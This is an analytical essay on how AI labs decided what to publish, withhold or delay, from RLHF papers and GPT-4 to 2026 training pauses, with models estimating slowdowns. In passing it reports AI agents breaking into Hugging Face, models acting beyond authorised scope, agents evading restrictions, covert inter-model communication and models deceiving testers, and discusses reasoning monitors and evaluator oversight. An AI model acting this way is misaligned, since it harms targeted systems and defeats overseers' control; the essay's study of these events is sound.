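Here *C* is the amount of computation, *c* is a floor that the loss cannot fall below, however much computation is used, and *a* and *b* describe how quickly the loss falls towards it. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4's computation is 1, *a* = 0.2, *b* = −0.1 and *c* = 1. GPT-4 would then have a loss of 1.2, and a model with a ten-thousandth of its computation would have a loss of about 1.5. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's actual loss shortly after the main run began, and the result matched the prediction closely. It also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict GPT-4's success rate on most groups of problems in a programming test.

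This is encouraging for a company deciding whether to spend a very large sum on one training run. OpenAI drew the graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1, as in the example, so readers can see that the curve holds but not how much computation GPT-4 used.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) highlights one part of GPT-4's feedback training that OpenAI did describe, the extra safety signal from its classifier with written rules. OpenAI therefore withheld its general training method but explained the part that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which roughly fits its 2022 reason for sharing.

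In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of its model's output. Its o1 model writes out a long passage of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make that reasoning productive. Users saw only a summary of it. OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the original: user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people. Monitoring works best if the model can reason freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it didn't want to show users text it hadn't trained that way.

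OpenAI's monitoring argument for hiding o1's reasoning is serious, but it doesn't rule out showing the reasoning to selected outside researchers. The competitive reason is easier to understand, since rivals who could read the reasoning could train their own models on it. OpenAI didn't give fear of a race as a reason. It published graphs showing that o1's scores on a mathematics exam rose with more training and more time to think, but it left the numbers off the computation axis, much as it had withheld the scale of GPT-4.

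### The record, work by work

The table lists what each lab released with each work, or soon afterwards. "Stated reason" means the lab's own explanation for publishing or withholding.

| Work | Paper | Code | Data | Weights | Product | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | | |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (with DeepMind) | Full | Yes, an open version | No | No | None | A step towards safe AI |
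| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Full | Small model only | Some human labels | Small model only | None | Making the method practical and safe for real tasks |
| Summarisation paper, 2020 | Full | To run 1.3-billion-weight models | Over 64,000 comparisons | 1.3-billion-weight models | None | Helping further research |
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | Full | No | No | No | Sold to developers | All developers should use good alignment methods |
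| ChatGPT, November 2022 | None, only a web page | No | No | No | Public chatbot | Learning from users' feedback |
| GPT-4 report, March 2023 | Results, little method | For running tests only | No | No | Chatbot and developer service | Competition and safety |
| o1, September 2024 | Results, little method | No | No, and reasoning hidden | No | Chatbot and developer service | User experience, competitive advantage, monitoring |
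| **Anthropic** | | | | | | |
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | Full | No | Prompt and tests | No | None | Safety requires understanding how systems work |
| Assistant paper, April 2022 | Full | No | Human comparisons | No | None | Researchers should share alignment data |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Full | No | Principles, prompts and sample answers | No | None until March 2023 | Making training goals readable |

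None of the works released with data had a product at the time, and none of the four OpenAI works with a product came with training data. Ten works are too few to prove much. The products also mostly came later, when rivals were stronger, and some of InstructGPT's data was customers' prompts, which OpenAI had reason to protect. Still, the pattern fits commercial secrecy better than fear of acceleration. A lab that feared acceleration would have worried most about the training method, but OpenAI published InstructGPT's method in full and withheld the rankings that gave its product an edge.

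By contrast, Anthropic published three detailed papers while it had no product on the market, and for part of that time it was holding back its chatbot. This record suggests that in 2022 Anthropic worried more about a public chatbot speeding up the AI race than about a paper doing so. That view is defensible if demand and investment speed up a race more than published training methods do. But OpenAI used its own version of the same method to build ChatGPT, which set off the rush to release chatbots.

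### Publication delays and system cards since 2025

Google DeepMind, which had long published more freely than most companies, also became more selective. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former research staff, that it had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its transformer papers today. Google introduced the transformer, the design that every large language model discussed here builds on, in 2017. Google DeepMind replied that the new policies would still let its teams publish and contribute to the wider field.

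The staff who spoke to the newspaper described the motive as commercial. Whatever the motive, a six-month embargo does little to slow other labs if any of them is close to finding the same result.

Companies with the strongest private models now mostly publish system cards instead of detailed training papers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting the style, which presents test scores, safety findings and admitted weaknesses together. The review describes this as transparency about both strengths and weaknesses. System cards show how a model behaves, but a reader may learn almost nothing from them about how the company produced that behaviour.

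Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, runs to more than a hundred pages, most of them about tests for dangerous abilities and troubling behaviour. It covers feedback training in a few sentences, which name human feedback, constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. It doesn't give the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model or the share of computation used for this stage, all of which a reader could find or work out for InstructGPT. The tests are probably more useful to regulators and customers than the training details would be, but without those details it is harder for outside researchers to learn why a model deceives its testers.

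Companies that release open weights, meaning model files that anyone can run and modify, have often explained more about their training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a paper describing the order of the training stages, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the rules for scoring answers and two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek did not release the training data. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI had released the weights, data, code and training recipe for Tülu 3. It said it wanted to close the gap between what companies and the public knew about this stage of training.

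R1 came out four months after o1 and showed users its reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. DeepSeek had its own reasons for openness, including the attention it brought to a company little known outside China. Because other companies now publish their feedback-training methods, a lab that keeps its own private can still protect its best models and any details only it has discovered, but no longer the general idea.

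## What ends a delay: rivals, safeguards or an agreement

Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers ends after six months, regardless of what others do. Labs have rarely held back whole models for a fixed period. They have usually waited for an event, such as a rival's launch or the completion of their own safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic also proposed that labs wait together, by agreement or under a law. The condition for ending a delay determines who controls its length and whether outsiders can tell if a lab has kept to that condition.

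### Waiting for a rival

Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A lab could make this its rule for every model.

The least patient lab sets the release date for everyone. Suppose three labs have equally good private models and would hold them back for 24, 18 and 3 months if no rival released first. The third lab releases in month three, which closes the gap between public models and the other labs' private ones, so the other two release as well. Adding a fourth lab could make that date earlier but not later.

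Having more labs shortens the delay even when nobody knows which one will release first. If each lab has a 10% chance of releasing in any given month, a single lab will wait ten months on average. With two labs the first release comes after about five months, and with five labs after about two and a half. These estimates are optimistic about how long a delay would last, because they assume that labs lose patience independently. OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours about Anthropic, so a lab that is waiting can make a rival impatient.

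If each lab allows itself to release a model slightly better than the best public one, rather than only match it, the labs can advance the frontier in turns. Ten releases, each 5% better than the last on some measure, compound to a 63% improvement without any lab making a large jump.

Once two models are public, anyone can run the same tests on both and see whether the newer one was ahead when it came out. Outsiders can therefore catch a lab that releases too early, but they have to rely on the lab's own account to know whether it ever delayed a release.

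### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Some people believed that Anthropic had made a stricter promise, never to release the most capable model. The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company published scores for Opus, the largest version, that beat GPT-4's on most of the standard tests it listed, and described Opus as leading "the frontier of general intelligence". A footnote mentioned higher scores that others had reported for a newer version of GPT-4, so Opus's lead was open to argument.

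Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had told him of a commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled talking to Amodei in late October 2022, while Anthropic was keeping Claude private. He came away thinking Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones and let others raise the standard of publicly available models. Both men were describing private conversations, and neither provided a document.

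Anthropic's defenders, some employees among them, relied on what the company had written down. The versions differ enough that Claude 3 could break one and respect another:

| Version of the promise | Where it comes from | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release only second-best models | Branwen's memory of a conversation | Yes, if Opus was better than every public model |
| Don't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz's memory of a conversation | It depends on whether a modest lead counts |
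| Be thoughtful about showing off frontier abilities | Anthropic's statement of March 2023 | Nobody outside the company can tell |
| Scale up only with the matching safeguards in place | Anthropic's policy of September 2023 | No, by Anthropic's own assessment |

Anthropic gave other investors a different impression. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This doesn't strictly contradict Branwen's version, because a lab can train a model without selling it. But a company that has raised billions for such a model will find it hard to sell only its second-best model.

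The two recollections agree with each other and with what Anthropic was doing in 2022, so Amodei probably did describe something like this as his intention. There is much less evidence that he meant it to bind the company for good. In 2025 Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of AI, argued in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* that Anthropic's leaders had let supporters believe in a restraint that the company never formally accepted. His complaint has force even if nobody lied, because a private assurance wins the support of people who fear a race without giving them anything they can enforce.

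By late 2026 Amodei was defending nearly the opposite policy. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices leads its rivals to improve theirs, because recruits, customers and journalists start asking them for the same. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October that this works only for a company at the frontier. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

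Zvi Mowshowitz used that footnote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that if a lab can set a good example from second place, its example is a weak reason for being first, particularly if its standards are still far too low, as he thinks Anthropic's are. Amodei would presumably reply that the example is more powerful from the leading lab. Neither offers a way to measure how much a lead improves safety or how much it speeds up development.

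### Waiting for safeguards

A lab can also tie a release to its own precautions. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised a pause in development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company took the idea from the biosafety levels of American laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A Level 3 model could give significant help to someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic had to protect such a model more heavily against theft and block its dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the launch.

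Under this rule, the release date does not depend on what rivals do. The lab tests the model, compares the results with a threshold and releases it when the matching safeguards work. But the rule addresses misuse and not acceleration, so a lab can release a model far ahead of every rival's if the model passes the tests or has adequate safeguards.

In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described the delay as painful, according to Infobae. Though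 short, the delay shows how such a rule is supposed to work, because a test result ended it rather than a competitor's launch. Three months later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections already in place, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

Under a safeguard rule, the lab writes the tests, chooses the thresholds, judges the results and can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the new version separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards regardless of what competitors do, including at least Level 3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models should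 present a strong argument that they aren't making catastrophe significantly more likely. The old policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic now says it will "strive to advance these recommendations", but it doesn't promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company stopping while the rest of the industry rushes on does not make the world safer. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic would pause had depended on its safeguards, but now depended partly on its rivals, as the 2022 delay had.

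Kaplan's argument is sound if the danger comes from whichever lab is most reckless, since the others can't remove it by stopping. But a pause can also show other companies and governments that a problem is serious, and give legislators a working practice to copy. A lab that keeps its promise only while doing so is easy gives them much weaker evidence that labs can bear such a rule.

An engineer who uses Anthropic's products made a harsher case in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published in June 2026. He noted that Anthropic made its pause commitment when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. He doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates can't show that it did. He accepted Kaplan's logic, and that worried him, because he thought that if a careful company can give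 up its main promise for good reasons, no promise of that kind will survive once it becomes a disadvantage. He overstated the loss when he called it Anthropic's last binding commitment, because several unilateral ones remain, though Anthropic can edit those too.

### The holds and pauses of 2026

After the policy changed, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back more than in any earlier year. The table lists their stated motives.

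| Lab | What it held back | How long | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | February to June | Misuse by hackers |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks in August | Agents' attack on another company |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Models' unauthorised actions in tests |
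| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September | Unauthorised behaviour |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | From September, until it trusts new safeguards | Agents evading restrictions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Open-ended, announced in November | Misuse |

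In these cases, the labs feared what people might do with a model or what the model might do by itself, not that they would set off a race. A rival's launch doesn't remove either of the dangers they feared.

The Mythos case resembles 2022 most closely, since Anthropic again had a strong model and kept it from the public for months. Amodei says the first Mythos-class models existed in February. Anthropic announced them in April and offered them to around forty companies, mainly for work on cyber defence. It opened them to the public in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In October, Amodei wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill. Amodei listed the delay as one of nine costly decisions in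 the company's defence.

Outsiders could see more this time, because the model's existence, the limited programme and the eventual launch were all public from April onwards. The February date and the reason for waiting still come from Anthropic, and a company might also start with a few dozen partners because a new model is expensive to run. A lab that shares a dangerous model with partners depends on the security of all of them, and here security was weaker than the plan required. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to a supplier's systems.

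In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to disclose a training pause. Its pause followed two incidents it had reported in late July, one involving Mythos 5.

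OpenAI then halted GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear example of a lab giving up a product for safety, and cancelling so close to the planned launch must have been expensive. A hold like this may never end in a release, though, because nobody will need the shelved model if OpenAI ships a better-behaved successor. Mowshowitz was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra in his review of Anthropic's prospectus that autumn.

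The July incident also revealed a weakness in every condition that depends on safeguards, which is that a lab can only wait for a fix if it knows about the problem. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed out that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

A lab that holds back a release can still use the model itself. Its engineers can write code and run experiments with it, so AI capabilities can advance faster inside the company while the public sees nothing new. This matters little in a race driven by customers and investors, but a great deal if AI does much of the work of building the next AI. Amodei's proposals in the autumn of 2026 mainly addressed this problem.

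### Waiting for a set time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage, and within 6 to 12 months might be able to take over much of the internet.

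Amodei had rejected earlier calls for a pause, including a 2023 open letter, because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. He compared testing the weak models of those days for dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so there is now plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the overhang argument had said that extra time would be more useful later, and Amodei was now saying that this point had been reached.

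On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has moved dozens of engineers to alignment, security and monitoring and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay therefore has no fixed end, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough.

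Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. Anthropic would probably lose less than that, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can improve its methods and train a better model when it starts.

Before the essay, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quoted this and took it to be the same delay, which the dates support. The reasons differ somewhat, since Amodei's essay also cited the quality of alignment. The prospectus also listed the risk that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".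 Five weeks later, the public heard about the delay as an example of responsible leadership.

The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, eleven days after their debut. MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But they evidently didn't regard six weeks as a serious loss.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story, described the November measures as a general halt to new releases. Business Today described a halt covering only some frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The narrower account fits better, since Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

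In the most unusual measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Researchers can use the model for safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days for much more capable models and let an expert agency lengthen it.

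How much such a wait slows a lab depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it makes capabilities research *g* times as fast as the old model did. During a wait of *w* days, researchers complete *w* days of work at the old speed when they could have completed *gw*. Afterwards they make up the difference at the new speed, so the lab falls behind by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days. Some invented values for *g* give these delays:

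| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic released several models during that year, so a single new model probably adds much less than a doubling. On those figures, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic's progress back by only a few days. The setback would be larger if AI came closer to building its own successors, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

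The exemption for safety work is hard to apply. Anthropic's 2023 classification counts feedback training as alignment work, although this training also makes models more useful. If the company still uses these categories, its researchers could spend the 14 days using the new model to improve feedback training, and the results would go into the next product.

### Who can check a wait

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see when pretraining begins. The engineer behind Tech Trenches made this his main objection. He said the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day rule or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model. He compared the rule with the written instructions he gives his own coding agents, one of which ignored a rule in capital letters.

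He conceded that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus statement is better evidence than any for the 2022 delay, which no securities filing described at the time. It confirms that a delay took place but gives little information about what Anthropic does with the extra weeks.

Embedded evaluators could provide a better check. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside experts, such as METR, continuing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He considers this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares it with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The alternative is for the company to report on itself. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting the limits of this in Anthropic's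 long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

An evaluator with full access could confirm when pretraining started and inspect the records of the 14 days, but it is unclear whether evaluators have such access. METR's report on Anthropic's speed was an outside measurement, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz wrote in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing good things by letting evaluators in, but weren't giving them the full access the companies had promised. He thought that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, which makes open access harder to grant. Secrecy meant to keep training methods from rivals can therefore also keep evaluators from finding a broken promise.

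### An agreement or a law

If the least patient lab sets the date, a lab can lengthen the delay only by getting that lab to wait too. In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company would slow down if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. The engineer at Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse. His prediction is reasonable, but a lab loses nothing by accepting a conditional offer, and if every lab made one, each could stop without falling behind. The difficulty is verifying that the others have really stopped.

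Amodei's September plan has three parts, which he said need not come in strict order:

- Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

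He noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among AI labs to slow down could look like such a restriction.

Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. He also noted that its core business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The November measures go a little beyond his reading, because Anthropic postponed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait on its own. But they are small compared with the plan in the prospectus, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei presents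 them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He would rely mostly on a law covering only frontier companies. They would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a launch, a training run or internal use. To control the overall pace, he would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he would leave the thresholds to an expert agency and doesn't suggest any values.

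Such a law would solve two of the problems with voluntary conditions. It would stop the least patient American lab from determining when the others release their models, and Anthropic could no longer decide alone what counts as safe enough. Amodei made the argument against his own company's experiments when he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The law would still not bind Chinese labs, but Amodei thinks the United States can slow them by other means, chiefly export controls on chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

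Amodei continues to reject a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion. He also asked Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

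There is also some doubt about what Anthropic wants from Congress. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting there. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his position after the criticism, and an Anthropic policy employee had already said the company would revise the part on state law. Tech Trenches trusted the leaked draft more because Anthropic hadn't written it for the public, and noted that Amodei's essay named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

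The same critic objected that a company with $81 billion from its share sale can easily bear government tests, a resident evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days, while a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier would struggle. This difference gives Anthropic a selfish reason to support the law. It is also a reason to design the rules carefully, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that having fewer competitors usually makes a race safer.

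On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. They gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so no one could tell when the commitment applied.

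People disagree about whether a government could impose a delay without new legislation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. A reader replied that no existing law allows this, and that passing a new one would take more time than the group's forecasts leave.

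## Whether holding back slowed the field

According to NDTV, Amodei told Kamath that because Anthropic waited to release Claude, "probably the world gained a few months". He didn't explain how he reached that figure. Any such estimate depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had acted differently, and people who argue about the 2022 hold often assume different alternatives.

### Claude released early, or Claude never built

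Whether Anthropic slowed the field by holding back Claude depends on what would have happened if it had released the model to the public in mid-2022. If the boom that followed ChatGPT would have started in August instead of November, waiting gave the world three more months of calmer development.

If Amodei and his colleagues had never founded Anthropic, there would have been no Claude to release or hold back. Comparing that world with the real one shows the effect of the lab existing at all. OpenAI would have heard no rumours about Claude in November 2022 and might have kept to the March launch it had considered. Other labs would not have had Anthropic's papers and published comparisons, and investors would have had one fewer company to back.

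Anthropic's supporters can cite the hold as evidence that the company slows AI down, and its critics can reply that it speeds AI up by competing. Both can be right, because the hold may have slowed the field compared with an early launch even if the company as a whole sped it up. The record of past holds is relevant to a lab deciding whether to release a finished model, but it is only a small part of what someone needs to know before funding or joining a new safety-focused lab, because that decision depends on how another competitor would affect the race.

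Some critics go back further, to the founders' years at OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of them guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, makes what he calls a wild guess that his own work there between 2017 and 2020 may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither guess comes with a calculation, and the first covers a whole company while Christiano's covers only his own work.

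### Putting numbers on the hold

Call the field's pace 1 when a popular public chatbot exists, and let *d* be the share of that pace that depends on the chatbot. Without it, the field moves at a pace of 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a 30-day month without a chatbot brings as much progress as 24 days with one. Postponing the first popular chatbot by *m* months therefore sets the field back by

$$\text{slowdown} = d \times m$$

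months. Investment takes time to turn into better models, but that doesn't change the result. An earlier launch would bring the whole build-up forward by *m* months, so the difference still comes to *d* × *m* once the build-up is complete.

Nobody has measured *d*, and the earlier sections give only a range for *m*. Three sets of assumptions show how much depends on them:

- No effect. Claude attracts little notice in 2022 and ChatGPT starts the boom anyway, so *m* is 0. Or the field's pace depends on other things, so *d* is 0.
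- A small effect. Anthropic could have launched a popular Claude at the end of August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and a fifth of the field's pace depends on a public chatbot. The slowdown is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days.
- A large effect. Anthropic could have launched in mid-May, within weeks of training the first version, and half the field's pace depends on a public chatbot. The slowdown is 6.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 months.

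If Amodei meant that the race started a few months later than it would have, his claim requires only that *m* be between about 3 and 6, which is plausible if Claude would have become popular. If he meant that AI is now a few months less advanced than it would have been, only the large case supports him. With a three-month hold, *d* would have to be 1, meaning that AI made no progress until the public had a chatbot. That is false, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT.

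The large case leaves out two factors that would reduce the estimated slowdown. Claude might not have caught on, because it would have come from a small company with no partner like Microsoft. If its chance of a ChatGPT-sized success was one in two, the expected slowdown falls from 3.25 months to 1.6. According to the overhang argument, progress may also speed up after a delay. If that recovers two-thirds of the lost time, the expected slowdown falls to about half a month.

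The same formula applies to the world without Anthropic. The table assumes that OpenAI would then have launched its first chatbot in March 2023, which treats the Reuters account of the rumours as accurate.

| What Anthropic does | First popular chatbot | Field compared with reality, *d* = 0.2 | Field compared with reality, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude in mid-May 2022 | 6.5 months earlier | 1.3 months ahead | 3.3 months ahead |
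| Releases Claude at the end of August 2022 | 3 months earlier | 0.6 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |
| Holds Claude back, as it did | 30 November 2022 | No difference | No difference |
| Never exists | 3.4 months later | 0.7 months behind | 1.7 months behind |

On these assumptions, holding Claude back slowed the field about as much as Anthropic's existence as a competitor sped it up. The last row is an upper limit on the effect of the rumours, because OpenAI had only considered the March date. It leaves out Anthropic's other effects as a competitor, including those of the money it later attracted and any influence it had on other labs' safety practices.

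### The argument over Christiano's estimate

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, which other researchers disputed in the comments. He responded to the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. He wrote that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now", which Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* later quoted. He thought a company could get nearly the same product by training a model to imitate good conversations.

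This came weeks after ChatGPT's success and baffled one commenter, who thought feedback training (RLHF) was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The commenter credited most of that to RLHF, and doubted that another lab would soon have done the same, because no lab focused on capabilities had built the machinery for it.

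Christiano thought the interface mattered more. Anyone could try ChatGPT and talk to it directly, and few people had noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He argued that they would have noticed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He accepted that someone might reasonably call the launch a very destructive decision, but not that it had added $10 billion in investment that would never otherwise have come. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

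He also objected to how the commenter assigned credit. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the original GPT-3 release had all influenced how much money went into AI. If each gets credit for a very large effect, the effects add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

The two came closer to agreeing once they considered total investment. The commenter guessed that all investment in AI in 2023 would total $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was happy to accept that, and thought a 2% to 5% rise in total investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT launch as a whole.

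Simple proportion gives a similar answer, since 2% to 5% of a year is one to two and a half weeks. The commenter instead estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that money that followed ChatGPT would go perhaps three to five times as directly into building AGI as the average AI dollar, and that there was a small chance the launch had changed the race drastically. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the rest of the commenter's figure depends on that small chance.

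If OpenAI had skipped ChatGPT and released GPT-4 as its first chatbot, the first popular chatbot would have arrived 104 days later, or about 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks therefore implies a *d* of 0.07 to 0.27, and the commenter's range implies at least 0.54. The top of the commenter's range puts *d* above 1, which makes sense only if the public would have gone without a good chatbot for more than 15 weeks. The assumed values of 0.2 and 0.5 roughly match the two sides of this dispute, though both were guessing.

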